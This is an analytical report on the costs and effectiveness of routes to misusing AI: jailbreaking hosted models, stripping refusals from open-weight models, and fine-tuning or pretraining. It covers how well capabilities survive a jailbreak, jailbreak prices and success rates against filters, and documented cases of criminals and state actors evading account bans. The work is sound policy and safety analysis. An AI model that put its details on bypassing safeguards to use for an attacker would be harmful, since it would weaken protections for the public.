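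Stronger models lose much less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five models made by their employer, Anthropic, using multiple-choice tests of biology and scientific reasoning. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%, and the jailbroken version still beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five tests.

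Even 7.7% probably overstates the loss for a capable attacker, who would choose the best jailbreak rather than an average one. The strongest attack in the study lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. It also got past Anthropic's filters on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests, whereas most of the other jailbreaks almost never did. The average therefore includes many attacks that would fail against the protected product. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

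Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on a task with many steps, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40%. An analyst might deduct 2% for a skilled attacker who wants questions answered, but for a long task the right deduction could be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

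Removing safeguards also affects some capabilities more than others. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compared six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion weights before and after an alteration that suppresses refusals. Their general-knowledge test scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, and four of the six models scored slightly higher afterwards. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that altered reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, typically scored 5% to 30% lower on harder problems in mathematics, science and logic.

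A more careful alteration seems to avoid most of this loss. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* quotes a paper on Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from the developer of Kimi K3. An expert removed K2.5's refusals in about ten hours with less than $500 of computing, and the altered model "appears to have retained nearly all of its capabilities". A general-knowledge score alone would not show whether a cheaper alteration had preserved the model's capabilities as well.

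### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals gives access to what it already knows, but a determined actor could also train it to get better at causing harm. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much more capable of harm such training could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This adversary could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do a great deal of further training on an existing one. The criminal group would have to spend its entire $1 million on computing to reach that minimum.

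The researchers trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing and then to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, in both fields, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, in biology. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level in both fields. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

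Further training substantially improved the altered model's performance in biology. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it led by one point. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. It was generally the best open-weight model by a small margin, but it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

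Further training for cybersecurity made little difference. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, and every model tested, including o3, failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its results. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, which specialist training did not fix.

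OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it. The comparison may overstate what gpt-oss adds, because the rival open-weight models did not receive the same training and might have improved too. It may also understate it, because Wallace and colleagues had fairly small training sets and admit that other methods could have drawn more capability out of the model.

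Anyone can now download better models than gpt-oss, so gpt-oss adds even less to what a malicious actor can do than it did at release. But the worst case estimated for it in August 2025 is not an upper limit on what an actor can do with later models, which are already much more capable in cybersecurity.

### How far the best open-weight models trail

In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, begins after the intruder gains initial access, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. They report that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best hosted models did so in six and seven.

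The gap was wider in a test of writing exploits for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The leading models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 never did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. K3 may have learned general skills from a teacher model but few offensive ones, though nobody has shown this. Whatever the cause, a model's general ranking is a poor guide to its ability in one harmful field, so analysts have to compare models on the specific task.

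The two network-attack scores also need adjusting before they can be used to compare an attacker's options. The institutes switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but an outsider would have to jailbreak the models. If jailbreaking lowered their scores by 40%, as in Anthropic's preliminary test, the leading models would reach step 17 too (28.5 × 0.6 = 17.1). With a 2% loss, they would still reach step 28. These loss figures come from different tasks and an earlier model, but the calculation shows that a hosted model's whole advantage could depend on the quality of the jailbreak.

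K3's score could also rise with more training. The institutes tested the model while Moonshot was still hosting it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the company later released the weights under a custom licence, so anyone with enough hardware can now train K3 further. The gpt-oss study suggests that such training may add little in cybersecurity, but it used a weaker model.

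An actor can also wait for open-weight models to catch up with hosted ones. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that recent open-weight models matched hosted ones released four to seven months earlier. Its best example was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a month before K3. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and in the 32-step attack it got as far as the older Opus 4.5. An actor who can wait half a year may get the same ability without jailbreaking anything, though the estimate covers only cyber skills and may not hold after the hosted models' large gains of April 2026.

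### Running costs and failed attempts

Once an actor has a suitable model, each use costs money. UK AISI priced one long attempt at the simulated attack at about $85 for either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on the prices developers advertise for their own services.

V4-Pro's attempt was the cheapest but made the least progress. It achieved less than Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model that is seven months older and was not a leader in cyber skill even when new. A fairer comparison uses only short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On these tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Open-weight models were between 2.5 and 45 times cheaper to use for work within their ability.

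For harder work, the useful figure is the price of a success:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an attempt costs $46 with K3, using the price for GLM-5.2, and $85 with a leading hosted model. If one in ten attempts with K3 succeeds, each success costs $460. If seven in ten succeed with the hosted model, each costs $121, plus a one-time $1,050 to find a jailbreak. K3 is then cheaper overall for up to three successes, and the hosted model is cheaper for four or more, provided that the jailbreak keeps working and doesn't weaken the model. These figures are rough because both prices are borrowed, and one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

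Outside a simulation, failed attempts also risk detection. The test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but a real intruder who fails nine times may be stopped before a tenth attempt. Wallace and colleagues make a similar point about gpt-oss, which they estimate would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Someone could make that many tries while searching published code for flaws on their own machines, but not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

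### The price of privacy

The $46 attempt runs on a company's servers. The company can charge so little because many customers share its chips, and it has a record of who paid. An actor who wants to run K3 privately has to rent 24 H100s for about $71 an hour, even when the chips are idle. If an attempt took ten hours (a hypothetical figure), it would cost about $710, roughly 15 times the price on the shared service, and the rental would still leave a payment record.

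The strongest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer, so the individual with $1,000 must choose between privacy and the best available capability.

For the criminal group, the risk of discovery can be the largest cost. Suppose discovery would cost it $500,000 in lost work and legal trouble. Suppose also that the chance of discovery over a year is 10% when jailbreaking a hosted model and 1% when using rented machines. (All three figures are invented.) The expected loss is then $50,000 on the hosted model and $5,000 on the rented machines. The $45,000 difference is more than three times the $12,600 labour cost of monthly jailbreaks, and it would pay for over 600 hours of private hardware. A group worried about discovery would choose the open-weight model even if it were less capable, as long as it could do the job.

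A state would probably accept a higher running cost to keep the work on its own chips.

### Two levels of ability, three actors

Cybersecurity is the best field for a full comparison because open-weight and hosted models have taken the same test. The lower level in the table is step 11 of the simulated attack, which GLM-5.2 reached on average and a hosted model had reached seven months earlier. The higher level is the performance of the leading hosted models in July 2026, which completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

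A figure counts as measured only if it comes directly from a test or a published price. Every other entry depends on an estimate or an invented number. Removing safeguards is listed as costing nothing at the lower level because the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and K3 hardly interfered with cyber tasks.

| Level and route | Individual ($1,000) | Criminal group ($1 million) | State ($100 million or more) |
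|---|---|---|---|
| Lower: pretraining | Out of reach (assumed) | Out of reach (assumed) | More than $34 million (assumed) |
| Lower: fine-tuning a base model | Out of reach (assumed) | Several thousand dollars or more (assumed) | Several thousand dollars or more (assumed) |
| Lower: open-weight assistant | $46 an attempt, so about 21 attempts (measured) | $46 an attempt (measured) or $71 an hour in private (assumed) | Running costs on its own chips (assumed) |
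| Lower: jailbreaking a hosted model | $24 to $278, plus $85 an attempt (assumed) | $24 to $278, plus $85 an attempt (assumed) | Same price, with greater concern about exposure (assumed) |
| Higher: pretraining | Out of reach (assumed) | Out of reach (assumed) | $700 million to $1 billion for the final run (assumed) |
| Higher: altering an open-weight model | K3 not good enough as released (measured); cannot afford much further training (assumed) | K3 not good enough as released (measured); further training might not be enough (assumed) | K3 not good enough as released (measured); cost of closing the gap unknown (assumed) |
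| Higher: jailbreaking a hosted model | An expert costs $1,050, just over budget; about 70 hours for a novice (assumed) | $12,600 a year with monthly fixes (assumed) | Up to $54,600 a year with weekly fixes, plus exposure (assumed) |

The jailbreak prices at the lower level come from FAR.AI's tests of less protected models, which are assumed to have the necessary cyber skill.

At the lower level, stronger safeguards on hosted models would barely raise anyone's costs, because an actor could switch to an open-weight assistant for $46 an attempt. At the higher level, they can be the main obstacle, because the only other routes are to pretrain a model for hundreds of millions of dollars, to improve an open-weight model by an unknown amount, or to wait. The boundary between the two levels moves whenever someone releases a better open-weight model. The boundary used here dates from July 2026, before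 GPT-6 Astra raised the capability of hosted models again.

### From effort to expected harm

A regulator who knows that a jailbreak takes seven hours still needs to know how much harm that delay prevents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example concerns a hosted model and novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

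The developer first pays testers to get harmful requests answered and records how long each one takes, adding time for the accounts they would have lost. Experts then estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they would persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. These estimates give a yearly risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, p(t) the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) the distribution of how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The model's contribution, or uplift, is R with the safeguarded model available minus R without it. (The formula printed for the second case uses the success curve of the unprotected model, apparently by mistake, since the paper's definitions call for the curve without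 the model.)

Safeguards enter by stretching time:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests a week needs r/Q weeks to make r requests. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) weeks, so attackers take longer to reach the same chance of success, and some give up first.

As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year each spend 20 weeks on an attempt, and each success does $10 million of damage. Without the model, 1% succeed, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. With an unprotected model, 3% succeed and the expected harm is $30 million. Now suppose the model has safeguards, and people spend a week evading them for every week of useful work. In 20 weeks, they get only as much done as they would in ten with the unprotected model. If that gives them a 1.4% chance of success, the expected harm is $14 million. The safeguards have cut the model's contribution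 to expected harm from $20 million a year to $4 million.

A seven-hour jailbreak takes up less than 1% of an attempt lasting twenty working weeks, or 800 hours. Keeping up with monthly fixes would require five jailbreaks, which take about 4% of the time. A novice who took ten times as long for each would need 350 hours, or 44% of the time. The safeguards therefore work well against someone who has to find each jailbreak alone, but they barely hinder someone who can copy a working one.

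For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want the testing to continue after release. They simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, and the risk takes three months to cross the limit because attempts to cause harm take time. A developer who promised to respond within one month would be quick enough. The method doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests, because the damage might come before any fix.

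The researchers call the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and its result can be no more accurate than the experts' guesses about attackers. It can still show which guess matters most. In the invented example, that may be the 1% success rate without the model. If a free open-weight model already gave attackers a 3% chance, the hosted model would add nothing, with or without safeguards.

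### Does the model add anything?

Critics of expensive safeguards argue that the price of bypassing them hardly matters for many harms, because the model's marginal risk (what it adds to what people could do without it) is small. They argue that much dangerous information is already public, and that the hard part of making physical weapons is laboratory skill, which people learn through hands-on practice. They also argue that a model's high score on a biology test doesn't show whether people do better with its help, which is what matters.

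The best evidence for this view is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

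The companies' safety classifiers were switched off for the trial, so participants got much of the benefit of a bypass without paying for one. Access to the models still didn't produce a significant improvement. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and participants with access to the models became less convinced over time that the models helped. If free access to an unfiltered model makes little difference, raising the price of a jailbreak from $58 to $14,200 would prevent little harm of this kind.

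But the trial was too small to rule out a considerable effect. Only nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had expected, so it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The group with the models also got further in 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.059).

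The study also used models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. It is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about newer models or people who already have some skill.

Other evidence suggests that models do offer more than a search engine. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), by the online counter-terrorism non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports a test of 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. The non-profit judged that around a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The test covered 26 of 151 types of misuse, in English, and used single questions, so persistent questioning might have extracted more.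 However, it graded only the text of the answers and didn't observe anyone trying to use them. An answer can improve on a web search and still leave a beginner unable to do the work, so this result doesn't contradict the trial.

The objection is much weaker in cybersecurity, where a person doesn't need a laboratory to turn a model's answer into harm. K3 carried out the simulated attack itself once someone had given it access to the network. A person with no hacking skill could in principle get the same result, at least against a poorly defended target.

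The answer also depends on what a model is compared with. The laboratory trial compared models with the internet, while OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with other models. A new model can add a lot to what the internet offers but almost nothing to what earlier models could do. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them making a large difference. For example, if ten releases each raised an attacker's chance of success by 5% relative to the previous release, together they would raise it by 63%.

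## What offenders actually use

If bypassing safeguards costs so much less than training a model, criminals will probably rent, steal or download existing models, and only states or people who need a model for a narrow task will do much training. The public evidence fits this prediction. However, most of it comes from companies that monitor their own servers, so it covers misuse of hosted models far better than private use of downloaded ones.

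### Criminal chatbot services

Since 2023, sellers on underground forums have offered chatbots for writing malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites, often under names that suggest a purpose-built criminal AI. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of these services. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 14 such services. On two public hosting platforms, they also found 198 free chatbots that would do similar work.

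The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, seven of them by paying, and tried to identify the model underneath.

| Number of services | What they ran on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Network traffic, hosting page |
| 2 | Older OpenAI models from the Davinci series | Source code |
| 1 | Probably a Davinci model | The service's own claim |
| 1 | Probably GPT-3.5 | Labels in network traffic |
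| 1 | Probably an altered version of Meta's Llama 2 | A download link in the project's files |
| 2 | Jailbreaks for existing models | Source code |
| 5 | Unknown | Never obtained |

None of the nine services showed any sign of running on a model its seller had pretrained. The free chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and one open-weight model. Three of the paid services stopped working when OpenAI retired its Davinci models in January 2024, which would not have happened if they had run on their sellers' own models.

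The sellers' income helps explain why they didn't build their own models. Lin and colleagues traced payments to one well-known service and found that it took in $28,325 in less than two months of 2023, or about $16,000 a month. At that rate, the seller would need 21 years to earn $4.1 million, the cost of the chip time for Olmo 3.1 at late-2026 prices. Lermen and colleagues budgeted $200 in 2023 for removing a model's refusals, which two monthly subscriptions to the service, at €109 each, would have covered.

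The researchers paid for that service and two others but received nothing, and other buyers complained of the same. Some of the $28,325 may therefore have come from people who got no product, and delivering nothing costs a seller even less than supplying a jailbreak.

The five missing services leave some doubt, and the researchers warn that they could study only the services they found. They describe the well-known service as fine-tuned rather than prompted, so its seller may have done some training, but on someone else's model.

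In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a similar product, an underground toolkit whose seller advertised it as custom AI for cyberattacks and promised privacy. According to Tom's Hardware, the toolkit actually used open-source software to connect customers to existing commercial models such as Gemini, so their requests still went to the large AI companies' servers.

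Some buyers don't get the model they paid for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole the customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers.

These services mostly sell convenience. Their prices in 2023 ranged from $5 to $199. Several charged about $90 a month, so the individual with $1,000 could have subscribed for 11 months without knowing how to jailbreak anything. A new criminal chatbot on sale is therefore not evidence that criminals can now train models.

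### The supply of altered models

Offenders who want more privacy can download a model whose refusals someone else has removed. In May 2026, WXXI News reported that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. The total is higher because people also use other methods. None of these models required new pretraining, because they all started from weights that a developer had already trained.

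The alterations appear to work. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, including two altered ones that complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests.

However, the number of altered models is a poor guide to the number of offenders, because one enthusiast can upload the same model in several sizes and formats. Download counts have similar problems. A person may download a model out of curiosity and never run it, or download it once and share it with a thousand people. If people downloaded altered models 100,000 times (an invented figure), there could be 100 dangerous users among them or only one.

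Many users also have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Noam Schwartz of Alice told the US broadcaster NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. A counter-terrorism researcher said in the same NPR article that police could use them to simulate attacks. Several people on the social network X said they used altered models to make pornography.

Evidence of harmful use is still anecdotal. Alice found a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted AI help with scam calls, and another who recommended software for removing a model's refusals. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack in the United States. Neither case shows that the model gave useful help, or that anyone carried out the scam calls or the attack.

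### What the companies have caught

Developers have much better records of misuse on their own servers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the account holders, 67% had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after breaking in. The share that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the increase.

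Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail about what their owners did, so the percentages describe well-documented offenders rather than all offenders.

The offenders range from amateurs to apparent state spies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. A year later, the company described an espionage group whose methods and targets fit those of a Russian state service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and had AI agents rewrite its malware whenever security products detected it. It used a commercial model for this work despite its apparent state backing and its strong need for secrecy.

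Many offenders spend nothing on bypassing a model's trained refusals, because each of their requests looks harmless. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model read like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single conversation showed the deception or the charges to users. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes covert influence accounts that asked ChatGPT to write code for automating logins and to tidy lists of usernames.

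OpenAI has said that offenders "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" rather than gaining new offensive abilities. This may be less true of the more autonomous attacks in Anthropic's later report, but those attacks also relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. Anthropic thinks AI changed the cost of the labour involved.

Some criminals have connected their malware to a hosted model. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reports that certain malware requested code from Gemini while running. The attacker doesn't have to put a model on the victim's computer, but this also gives Google a chance to cut off the malware's access.

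### How offenders keep their access

Anthropic's cases suggest that an account ban can be only a small setback. In May 2026, the company banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Some of the research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, although Anthropic doesn't claim the scientists intended harm. The operator regained access within days.

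The platform's developer also built a fallback that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic's stronger safeguards therefore redirected these requests instead of stopping them, as the comparison with Schneier's safe suggests. In another case, though, Anthropic's filters restricted a researcher working on bird flu to two of its weakest models, which the company believes gave only limited help.

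Other offenders routinely use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that this was becoming more common. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing software they wanted to run on DeepSeek. An offender may therefore use a hosted model for the hard part of the work and a cheaper or more private one for the rest.

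Some offenders also avoid paying for access by using stolen API keys. An API key is a code that lets a program use a company's model, and the company bills the key's owner for that use. Anthropic found that one French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. Members of the ShinyHunters criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

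Someone who uses a stolen key pays no usage fees. UK AISI priced a long simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at $85 an attempt, so a hundred attempts would cost the key's owner $8,500. Stolen keys therefore remove much of the advantage that open-weight models have in running costs. The thief also hides behind the owner's identity, which reduces the risk of exposure until the owner notices the bill or the company notices the activity.

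Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, a case of distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may have pushed offenders towards weaker models, but the findings would look the same if Anthropic had failed to detect other misuse of its strongest models.

### Terrorist plots and attacks

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker listed more than 30 cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 different tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

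These figures show that violent people already use AI. They don't show that AI caused the deaths, since some attackers would have gone ahead without it. The total also doesn't separate hosted models from downloaded ones, or show how many attackers had to bypass a safeguard. The range of tools suggests that attackers would still have plenty of alternatives if one company improved its product. Pretraining a useful general-purpose model would have been far beyond a lone attacker's means.

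### Who trains or adapts a model

A few offenders run or train their own models, mostly where they need privacy or have a narrow task. Anthropic describes a Chinese military researcher, with links to the army's Academy of Military Sciences, who wrote software for planning attacks on air defences and connected it to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic doesn't report that the researcher pretrained or fine-tuned this model, and a downloaded one could have been sufficient.

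The same researcher used Claude to design and build the software. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, and Anthropic could see the change. People who work for the state evidently sometimes use a foreign company's model, despite the state's greater concern about exposure that earlier cost comparisons assumed.

A team of Russian freelancers did train a model while developing a swarm of armed drones that could choose targets without human approval. The model was an image classifier, trained on a rented machine with footage of fighting in Ukraine to tell enemy equipment from friendly. It was narrow, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the team started from existing weights. The freelancers used Claude to write much of the surrounding software. They claimed to have Russian state funding, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

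Anthropic also found that a researcher in a state-supported programme had used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for generating improved toxins. The stated purpose was medical, and Anthropic doesn't accuse the researcher of planning a weapon. Anthropic doesn't report any pretraining in this case either, but the case is consistent with the estimate that a small team can build specialised biological models. It also shows how hard it can be to decide whether someone who builds one is an offender.

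The clearest criminal example of adaptation comes from offenders who make sexual abuse imagery of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, reported in 2023 that offenders were fine-tuning openly released image models. The models' developers had already paid for pretraining, so the offenders did none themselves. Fine-tuning suits them because they want a particular kind of output that hosted services try to block, and they can fine-tune models on their own computers.

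Anthropic has accused Chinese AI firms of trying to replicate Claude's capabilities, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). Those firms train large models to compete commercially, and the accusation is not evidence that anyone pretrained a model in order to cause harm.

### What the evidence misses

Hosted models dominate these cases partly because their owners can see what users do. Suppose that 1,000 offenders use hosted models and another 1,000 use downloaded ones. If companies catch 10% of the first group and police discover 0.5% of the second, the public will hear about 100 cases of hosted misuse and five of private misuse. The two routes would be equally popular, but one would look 20 times as common. (All of these figures are invented.)

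Some private use has come to light only because the offender also used a hosted model. OpenAI learned of the plan to use DeepSeek because the account holders worked on it in ChatGPT, and Anthropic learned of the Chinese researcher's internal model because Claude helped build the software around it. Someone who used only a downloaded model would not have appeared in either company's report.

The companies also fail to detect some misuse of their products. Capital FM reports that one person asked Gemini for a complete guide to making biological weapons, a request that any monitoring system should notice. Anthropic considers asking so openly a sign that an offender isn't very sophisticated, because more capable offenders make their requests look legitimate. It also says it chose its published cases because they were notable or new, so they are not typical of misuse.

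The bias matters less for the prediction that criminals rarely pretrain models. A group that did so would need many chips and experienced staff, and it would have to advertise if it sold access. Investigators who examined criminal products found other companies' models inside them. But a state could train a harmful model in secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that states haven't done so.

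The evidence isn't enough to show whether offenders prefer jailbroken hosted models or altered open-weight ones. Cases that begin with an arrest would be more informative than those that begin with an account ban, because police who search a suspect's computer can find a downloaded model as well as a record of chatbot use. But these cases take months or years to reach court, and offenders may have moved to newer models by then.

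## How cheaper training and open releases change the comparison

A given AI capability gets easier to obtain over time because the cost of training a model that has it falls, and because a developer may eventually release an open-weight model that has it. An open release makes it unnecessary for an actor to train their own model, so their best route depends on whether training becomes affordable to them before such a release.

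### How fast training gets cheaper

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, a trend known as algorithmic efficiency. Published estimates of the reduction range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a model takes $30 million of computing to train today, matching its performance a year from now would cost $10 million at the low estimate and $500,000 at the high one.

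The low estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Their starting point was a known relationship between a model's error, its size and its training data:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. They assumed that better methods make a model perform as if it had more weights and more training data than it does, and estimated how fast these two effects grew. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the combined growth of the two effects gives the saving in compute.

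By this method, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out improvements in fine-tuning and the methods that let recent models reason before they answer.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about six times a year. This team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They then related capability to training compute:

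C = k × ln(F) + b

The relationship between capability and compute is C = k ln(F) + b, where C is capability, F is training FLOP, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, a year of better methods raised capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The weak point is k, which the team could estimate only from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The first two generations imply annual savings by factors of five and four, and the third implies a factor of 20. Including statistical error widens the range to 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the third result but had no strong reason to discard it.

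The high estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the smallest training run needed to match a benchmark score, and measures how fast that run shrinks after the score is first reached. The median across score levels was a 16-fold reduction per year. An average weighted by the researcher's own judgement was 57-fold, which rounds to 60.

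| Estimate | Models covered | What it measures | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012 to 2023 | Pretraining compute for a given prediction error | About 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, without distilled ones | Training compute for a given capability score | About 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023 to 2025 | Smallest training run that reaches a given benchmark score | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |

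MIRI's range applies to the researcher's overall forecast of 20 times for the following year. Estimates for individual score levels varied from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, so no single figure from this method is reliable.

In a discussion below the full post, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. The researcher removed both, and the weighted average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted this but objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and that some test questions leak into the training data. Reasoning models also move some of the compute from training to use, which a count of training compute misses. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up, and expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold within a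 year.

### Which estimate suits an attacker

Someone who wants to reproduce an existing capability is a follower, so MIRI's measure seems the closest fit. But followers catch up quickly partly because they can train on the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example in which the student model kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

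An attacker can rarely count on this saving, because a hosted teacher model's safeguards hinder it, and an attacker with an open-weight teacher doesn't need to build a model. The fastest estimates therefore depend partly on conditions that someone forced to build from scratch wouldn't have. For that person, three to ten times a year is a more reasonable assumption than 60.

The Epoch AI newsletter gives its writer's best guess as about ten times a year, the top of that range, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It attributes much of the progress to better training data rather than new algorithms. Outsiders don't benefit from data that a company has paid for and kept private.

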